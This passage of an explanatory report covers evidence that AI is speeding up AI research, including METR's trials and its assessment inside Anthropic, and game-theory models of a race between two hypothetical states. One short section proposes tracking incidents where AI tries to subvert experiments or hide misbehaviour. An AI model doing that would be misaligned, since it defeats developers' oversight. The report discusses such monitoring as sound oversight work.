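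The ratio would change during a takeoff, and Ord warns that a widening gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. On the fast path compared earlier, Belmar's takeoff begins six months after Arden's, when Arden's software is 2.6 times as good as Belmar's. Six months later the ratio is about five, and by month 17 it is nearly 40. On the slow path, the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 2.1 between months 6 and 12. If Belmar knows its lead time but not the speed of takeoff, it can't tell whether the gap is about to grow or shrink.

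### From a better model to a stronger military

Even a 40-fold advantage in software is not the same as a military advantage. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance by letting it attack the other's weapons with software the other cannot detect. A country can also lead in models while its rival leads in the manufacturing that AI-guided drones require. If Arden and Belmar took equally long to build a new drone, a six-month lead in AI would give Arden the drone at most six months before Belmar.

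Cyberattacks don't require new factories, so a lead in models could become useful within days. The lag of six to seven months in cyber skills is therefore more relevant to a near-term conflict than the average lag across many subjects. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there may not carry over to a well-defended military network.

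A follower can partly make up for a weaker model by using it more. At list prices, AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $85 a run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one attempt with the American model costs as much as about 70 with the Chinese one. Repetition helps when a model succeeds occasionally. Kimi K3, for example, completed a 32-step simulated attack in one run out of ten. Repetition is less likely to help with the Chrome flaws, where Kimi K3 never gained full control.

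How large a lead would be enough is a separate question, and it matters for both restraint and war. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. On a visit to Washington, Qian spoke with people who wanted a larger American lead before any slowdown, but none had a clear answer when asked how large it would have to be. Eight months might be enough at today's pace of progress but too little if China could enter a fast takeoff during the pause.

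## Experiments, staff surveys and an investigation inside a developer

How much AI already speeds up AI research partly determines how long an eight-month lead stays large enough. Researchers have timed programmers with and without AI, asked technical workers how much it helps them, and examined one developer's internal records. Their results range from a 19 per cent slowdown to a twelvefold gain. AI improved a great deal between the earliest and latest measurements, but much of the difference arises because some results measure the speed of a task, others a researcher's productivity, and others the pace of a whole company.

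### Timing programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They had to define each task before the toss, so they could not appear faster by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

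Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. After finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The slowdown result is out of date. Most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on large, mature projects they already knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models. The programmers also misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. This error has more lasting importance, because much of the later evidence relies on people judging how much AI helps them.

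METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new programmers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had probably made that more likely by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent left out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and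 the true time saving was probably larger than METR measured.

Another problem was that nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken programmers who ran several AI agents at once, because they could do something unrelated while an agent worked on it.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, trials with a fixed set of tasks, and trials in which each person works entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would prevent participants from holding back tasks, but even fewer people might agree to join. A trial inside a leading developer would reveal more about takeoff. However, the company would lose some of its researchers' output during the trial, and the loss would grow as AI became more useful.

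### Asking workers how much AI helps

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but the answers depend on what people think the question means. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. That is about 40 times as fast, but the researcher has gained very little if the dashboard adds little to the project and nobody would have built it without AI.

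METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. When METR asked about value at different dates in the same words, the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

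METR had several reasons to suspect that even the value figures were too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the misjudgements in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at finished work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

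Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, the median answer was a fourfold gain in productivity, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would make AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The essay considers this very unlikely.

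By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them on Slack with little effort.

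METR had already criticised Anthropic's methods in its May review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little information about the level of risk. It recommends that developers ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

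### From more code to faster progress

Counting output avoids the problem of people misjudging themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In a July note, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to work out how much more research an eightfold increase in code implies. Kwa's simplest formula is

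U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, and U is the increase in their total output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI does nothing to speed up the other half of the work.

The formula also assumes that coding and other research work can partly replace each other, but Kwa found that varying this assumption hardly changed the answer. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers who can code faster will spend more of their time on other work. They must then code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the extra time for other work raises their total output 2.75-fold. If the two are good substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, at only about four times the old speed, and their total output rises 3.1-fold. The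 two results are close partly by luck, because they agree best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is near the eightfold rise in this case.

The result is more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed one half, a rough median of what colleagues found reasonable, and did not vary it. The formula gives a gain of 1.9 if the true share was 30 per cent and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent.

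When researchers become more productive, a company's progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites Greenblatt's estimate that the speed of progress depends on labour raised to the power of 0.55 and computing power raised to the power of 0.45. With the same computing power, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive. The last column of the table applies this estimate to the results obtained under several assumptions about the code.

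| Assumption about the additional code | Gain in researchers' output | Gain in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| AI speeds up routine code more, and also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Only 2.5 times as much of the code is really useful | 1.6 | 1.3 |

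The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's first trial, where programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth. Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the spring of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so the earlier figure already included most of any wordiness. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

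The last row of the table reflects an objection from Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial. If AI writes code that is 1.5 times as long, and about half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. Rush also thought it plausible that AI had doubled researchers' output, but did not think one measurement could establish it.

Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it and that its staff have more ideas for new projects than they can pursue, which suggests where the other delays arise.

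How long people remain a limit depends on whether AI can also decide what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked Claude to suggest the next step without showing it what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But in 127 moments chosen because the researcher had made a good decision, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude had become a useful check on researchers' mistakes but was still far from replacing their judgement.

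AI performs much better when someone has already set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these speed-ups do not carry over to training its real models, because the starting code leaves unusual room for improvement.

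### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on company-wide progress comes from an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for internal models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, surveys and the cost of running AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

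METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation METR offered for the lower figure is that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make later growth look too fast. Another is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone would be the better guide.

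METR combined the index with its other evidence and judged that the pace had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with it, but some did not. METR had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, because improvements get harder to find and progress has depended heavily on growth in computing power. This makes it less likely that its staff simply found what they expected.

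METR also tried to establish what caused the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training computing power faster than before, but there were other possible causes besides AI, such as better training methods found by people. METR thought that these other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its estimate that AI causes about four fifths of the acceleration applies only to October 2026 and, as Infobae reports, is very uncertain.

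If progress runs at twice its old pace and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used to revise its forecast. Under Greenblatt's rule, AI would have to make researchers about 2.5 times as productive to have this effect, which matches Kwa's central estimate for the spring. If progress runs at 1.3 or 3 times its old pace, the ends of METR's range, AI would have to make researchers about 1.4 or 4 times as productive.

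The staff's twelvefold gain does not fit these figures. If it applied to all of the company's research labour, AI would be multiplying the pace by nearly four, compared with about 2.1 at the top of METR's range. The match with Kwa's estimate provides only limited confirmation, because Kwa also works at METR and Greenblatt's exponents are uncertain. But the calculation shows that individual researchers can make large gains while the company as a whole speeds up only modestly.

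METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, after considering limits on algorithmic improvements, data, and computing power for training and experiments. If the finding is right, it weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power for experiments will soon halt the acceleration. But METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

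METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration because the index covers tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

People and AI still did most of the work together. Staff told METR that research was going faster mainly because AI assisted people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A doubling achieved this way could be the start of a takeoff, or a temporary speed-up that ends when the work still done by people limits the pace. METR's findings on bottlenecks suggest that further acceleration is more likely than a quick end, but they do not show how fast progress would be once people were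 no longer needed.

### The missing models and the missing evidence

Someone who tracked only Anthropic's public models would have measured a smaller acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, traces how the estimates rose within a few weeks. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, METR saw scores for three of these models, which had finished training between July and October.

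The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error, so the internal models are more useful for showing whether the acceleration has continued than for making this estimate. They would matter much more during a takeoff. If Arden's AI doubled in quality every month and Arden kept each model private for three months, the best public model would be only an eighth as good as the best internal one.

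Anthropic's public statements were also more reassuring than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup by a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

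The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic had used a lasting, AI-caused doubling of its pace as a threshold for safety decisions. Readers would have concluded from the public version that the company was below this threshold, and from the private version that nobody could tell.

The public version of METR's November assessment also has large gaps. METR had given Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions relied on it. Several of the most important conclusions relied on the removed evidence.

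METR complained that, given the stakes, readers now had to rely on its judgement far more than they should, because they could not examine the evidence or compare it with evidence from elsewhere. Much of the evidence METR used was ambiguous, so another team with the same data might have reached a different figure.

McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who feared giving other developers a roadmap, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he added that the details were commercially sensitive and that faster progress elsewhere would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still reviewing, and promised that it would publish its own analysis within weeks.

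The fear of helping other developers is a good reason to withhold a description of a new training method. It is a weaker reason to withhold summary figures, such as how quickly training efficiency has improved, because these would help competitors much less. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to protect the same secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction. But Anthropic allowed METR to publish the conclusion that progress had roughly doubled, and the criticism that its August report had understated the acceleration.

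Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to the commentary on the findings, and Belmar would probably miss this part most. Belmar can use an index of past scores to see how fast Arden's AI has improved, but to judge whether progress will keep accelerating, Belmar would need to know whether experiments, data or human review will hold it back.

### What regular reporting could add

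METR investigated Anthropic at the company's invitation, and its results describe one company at one time. Two of the three internal models finished training between August and October, while METR was still investigating. A one-off investigation can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that developers could track continuously. Some are tests of AI models, while others come from staff surveys, daily operations or company accounts. Several would supply the data that growth models of takeoff lack.

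| Metric | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance | How fast the software is improving |
| How the company divides its computing power among research activities | How much AI labour it uses, and how much is left for experiments |
| Computing costs as a share of all research spending | Whether AI is replacing people in research |
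| Number and seniority of researchers | How fast human research effort is growing |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has not yet taken over |
| How far AI takes part in major research decisions | Whether people still choose the direction |

Outsiders could estimate the returns to research effort, r, from the growth of research inputs and the speed of software progress. They would no longer have to count published papers or guess a company's spending from press reports. Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable. For example, a fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced them or that the company is short of money. If computing costs and the use of AI agents rose at the same time, it would become more likely that AI had replaced them.

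Other metrics would show whether a developer could still oversee its research as it accelerated, though they would not help predict takeoff speed. Developers would record incidents in which AI tried to subvert experiments or hide misbehaviour, and would check how many faults in AI-written work had escaped review.

Some of the data already exist. Anthropic has published the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, and OpenAI has published how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths. But the companies measure different things, so nobody can use these figures to tell which is further ahead in automating its research.

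The two companies' figures also don't show what happens when a developer prefers not to share. The commentary on METR's findings supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena could obtain the redacted evidence once, but regular reporting would need a permanent arrangement that the companies trusted to protect their secrets.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. Suitable measures include how developers divide their computing power, the share of spending that goes on computing power, incidents of subversion and AI's role in major decisions. Totals would reveal little about any company's methods, which would answer much of McCandlish's objection. But they could also hide a change at the developer that matters most. If one of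 four equally large developers doubled its pace and the others did not change, the average would rise by only 25 per cent.

Arden's government could see each developer's figures and would know which one had accelerated. Belmar would see only the total and would have to trust Arden to report it honestly. Arden could share more with Belmar in confidence, but Belmar would then learn which of Arden's developers was worth copying or attacking.

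## Game-theory models of a race whose pace is uncertain

Sharing such data might calm the race between Arden and Belmar, or it might make both sides hurry. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied this problem with models in which each side chooses how much safety to give up for speed. None of these models has a separate variable for takeoff speed, so where it fits in each one is partly a matter of interpretation.

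### Giving up safety for speed

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

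With two teams, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η (eta) measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both, so when η = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the loser as a disaster.

Suppose η is 1 and both states know that Arden leads by 0.3. Belmar gets nothing if it loses, so it will accept almost any risk to win. It can raise its performance by up to 1 by reducing its safety. Arden can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than 0.3, which leaves at least a 70 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, Arden could win with complete safety. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1.

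In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The abstract calls it surprising that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives formulas for all three conditions for a race between two states. Suppose, for example, that each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, and that η is 1.

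If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, cutting safety by a tenth makes victory 10 per cent less valuable but raises the chance of winning only from 50 to 52.5 per cent, so both choose full safety. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, up to a maximum of 1. Weak states take risks because they will probably lose otherwise, while a state with a capability of 2 or more takes none. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, again up to 1.

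| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 2.9 | 0% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 8% | 23% |

A race between two strong, nearly level states goes from perfectly safe to extremely dangerous when they learn how close they are. When the stronger state has a capability of only 1.2, disclosure makes the race safer if its rival is far behind, because the leader no longer needs to cut corners on safety. The average risk rises here because close races are more common than races between two weak states.

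### How decisive a small lead is

In the calculations so far, the state with the slightly better performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this too strong an assumption for research, where luck matters. They instead make the chance that Arden wins

1 / (1 + e^(−m·d))

where d is Arden's lead in performance after both states have chosen their safety. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the better performer becomes certain to win.

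Suppose two evenly matched states with maximum enmity both set safety at 1, meaning complete safety, so that each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If m is 1, a state that cuts its safety to 0.8 raises its chance of winning to 55 per cent, but its AI would be safe only 80 per cent of the time, so its payoff falls to 0.44. If m is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 88 per cent and its payoff to 0.70. In that case it cuts safety, and its rival has the same reason to do so.

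Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness raises the risk whenever states do not know each other's capabilities, unless the risk is zero. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. As m falls, rivals who know they are close in capability gain much less from cutting corners, so they quickly become safer. When capabilities are private, weak states keep taking risks, and luck gives them more chances to win.

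The table applies the formula to two states with maximum enmity that know each other's capabilities.

| Decisiveness (m) | Risk of disaster if the states are level | Risk of disaster if one leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 6 | 67% | 19% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |
| Infinite (no luck) | 100% | 0% |

At m = 2, a state that trails by 1 still has a 22 per cent chance of winning, so it cuts corners in the hope of getting lucky. A large known gap removes all the risk only when luck plays no part.

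Disclosure also doesn't remove the danger if the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance through a failed test. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states then choose less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

### Takeoff speed as decisiveness

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states' beliefs about decisiveness to depend on how fast they think research will progress. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government began spending heavily and keeping its work secret. The case fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have encouraged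 spending and secrecy anyway.

One can extend their reasoning to takeoff. Suppose full safety would delay either state by six months. Arden's six-month lead then equals 1 in the model, and m depends on how much a month matters. In a slow takeoff, a state that arrives a few months late loses little, so m is low. In a fast takeoff, the same few months could settle the outcome, so m is high. But a fast takeoff that depended on a lucky discovery could have low decisiveness, because the state that was ahead might not be the one to make that discovery.

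The same formula suggests that uncertainty about the speed of takeoff can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two evenly matched states think m is equally likely to be 2 or 10. Each then behaves as if m were 6, which gives a 67 per cent risk of disaster. If they knew the true value, the risk would be either 0 or 80 per cent, an average of 40 per cent. The risk is higher under uncertainty because the states cut corners even when takeoff turns out to be slow, which they would have had no reason to do if they had known.

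That result does not always hold. If m is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, the uncertain states behave as if it were 1.75 and take no risk, whereas states that knew the true value would face an average risk of 17 per cent. Whether uncertainty about takeoff speed is dangerous therefore depends on how likely the states think a very decisive race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not study this kind of uncertainty, and both calculations assume that the two states hold the same beliefs.

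### When each side would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use almost the same formula to ask when states would choose to pause work on superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. This σ is simply one divided by decisiveness, and has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution in the growth models. With a lead of 1, the front-runner's chance of winning is 88 per cent if σ is 0.5 and 62 per cent if it is 2.

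Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which makes it faster but leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of experts about catastrophe from AI in general, so it is a weak estimate of the extra risk from racing. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

At σ = 0.5, racing against a rival that pauses would raise the front-runner's chance of winning only from 88 to 91 per cent. That gain does not justify a 15 per cent chance of wasting the victory, so the front-runner prefers to pause even if C is zero. Racing helps the laggard proportionally more, raising its chance from 12 to 15 per cent. If the winner takes everything, the laggard pauses only when C is above about 0.5.

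At σ = 2, the laggard already has a 38 per cent chance, and racing would raise it only to 40 per cent. Both states therefore prefer to pause, whatever the value of C.

| Technological uncertainty (σ) | Front-runner's chance of winning | When the front-runner pauses | When the laggard pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Always | C above 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 88% | Always | C above 0.5 |
| 2 | 62% | Always | Always |

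The table assumes a lead of 1, a winner who takes everything and a rival that pauses. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome Subversion when the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. The top row, where σ is 0.1, shows a weakness of the model. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from about one in 22,000 to one in 5,000, and the laggard still races unless a catastrophe would be very harmful. Few governments would start an expensive programme for such a small chance, but in the model racing has no drawback except the risk of catastrophe.

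When the two states are level and σ is 0.1, both race if C is below about 1.6, and both pause if C is above about 8.9. In between, each prefers to do whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, because the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

The result depends heavily on how much the winner gains over the loser. Roussel and colleagues include in this advantage how quickly a victory in AI becomes a military advantage, so takeoff speed enters their model directly. With σ at 0.5 and a lead of 1, the laggard prefers to pause at any value of C if the winner's advantage is 60 per cent of its maximum. A takeoff that left the loser with two fifths of the benefits would therefore remove the reason to race, which would return if the loser got nothing.

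Two features make the model more favourable to a pause than the paper's title suggests. First, one state always wins, even if both pause, so a "pause" is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. Second, Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it only changes which state gets superintelligence. If superintelligence might be impossible, both states could lose interest in racing for it, but the formula cannot represent that.

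### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Roussel and colleagues conclude that states will pause if a catastrophe is costly enough. By contrast, in the model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the cost of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when states deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The state that deploys first pays a cost I and receives a prize worth V if its AI is safe, which happens with probability π. It gives up a share S of the prize to the follower. If the AI is not safe, both states suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are

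leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in the payoffs for leading and following, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Leading is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not contain D.

Suppose I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.8 and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 37.5. At a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each prefers to deploy first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If D rises to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 while the upper one rises to 262.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

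The result depends on the catastrophe being shared. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike can expect to survive. If Belmar could escape the consequences of Arden's failure by waiting, D would no longer appear in the follower's payoff. In the example, Belmar would then wait until the prize was worth 37.5, and longer if the potential disaster were worse.

The suicide region also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower received 40 per cent of the prize, both thresholds would be 62.5 and the region would disappear. For this reason, Tan proposes agreements to share the benefits. These agreements would work only if the promise to share remained credible after one side had become much stronger.

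If a state thinks its rival is careless, the size of the disaster matters again, but a larger disaster now makes the state more willing to deploy. If Arden believes its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and Belmar's only 70 per cent, the threshold in the example falls from 12.5 to zero, so Arden would deploy for any prize to keep Belmar from deploying first.

The model's strongest assumption is that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state does not. With a prize of 20, both states would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than losing 14 or 20. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that once a race has begun, each side must expect the other to accelerate. That may be true of some races, but if the states can stop together, the model shows why they need an agreement rather than why one must fail.

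As Tan points out, neither threshold depends on how fast the value of AI grows. But faster growth leaves states less time to work on safety before they reach the lower one. Suppose the prize starts at 2, the cost is still 10, and the chance of safety rises to 63 per cent after a year of research and 86 per cent after two. If the prize doubles every year, deployment comes after about two years and five months, with a 91 per cent chance of safety. If it doubles every three months, deployment comes after less than ten months, and the chance is only 55 per cent. If AI also made safety research four times as fast, the chance would still be 91 per cent. In this example, a fast takeoff is more dangerous only if capability speeds up more than safety research does.

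### How soon the race will end

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The winner receives A and the loser B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. The gain from accelerating alone, before counting c, is

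(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. If c is 10, both accelerate. If c is 20, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each accelerates if it expects the other to.

The last result has the same cause as Tan's. Once Arden accelerates, both countries bear c in full, so Belmar adds no risk by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues accept that a second country racing might increase the danger. If it did, Belmar would have a reason not to accelerate even after Arden had.

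A fast takeoff would probably increase A − B, the gap between winning and losing. In the example, raising A from 100 to 200 increases the gain from accelerating alone to 36, so a cost of 20 no longer prevents a prisoner's dilemma. This assumes that c stays the same, but a faster takeoff might be harder to control.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In one version, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and both accelerate from then on. Suppose c is 10 and, while they wait for AGI, each country earns 5 a round if both keep to the baseline, 4 if both accelerate and 7 if it accelerates alone. Both can keep to the baseline if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 70 per cent, because the future earnings a country would lose by accelerating first are then too small to deter it.

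The chance of arrival is a matter of timelines, not takeoff speed. Short timelines weaken the threat of retaliation, and a fast takeoff increases the gain from cheating. A government that expects AGI to arrive soon but take off slowly could therefore have good reason for restraint if losing the race would do it little harm.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also finds that the length of the race matters. In its simulations, players copy strategies that have done well, and those who ignore safety move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In short races, where the final prize matters most, if ignoring safety makes players 1.5 times as fast, the practice spreads unless the chance of a setback is above about 78 per cent, even though everyone would be better off being safe once that chance exceeds 33 per cent. In long races, where steady earnings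 matter more than the final prize, safe strategies do better even when the chance of a setback is 60 per cent.

Han and colleagues report that these results hold whether the setback harms only the careless player or is shared. This difference, which decides the outcome in Tan's model, therefore matters much less when players can respond to each other over many rounds and copy what works.

Repeated play does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse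 or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation is easier when the shared danger is large. But Root's result suggests that a long race is not enough to produce restraint if the players can damage each other's projects.

### Whether anyone can check a pause

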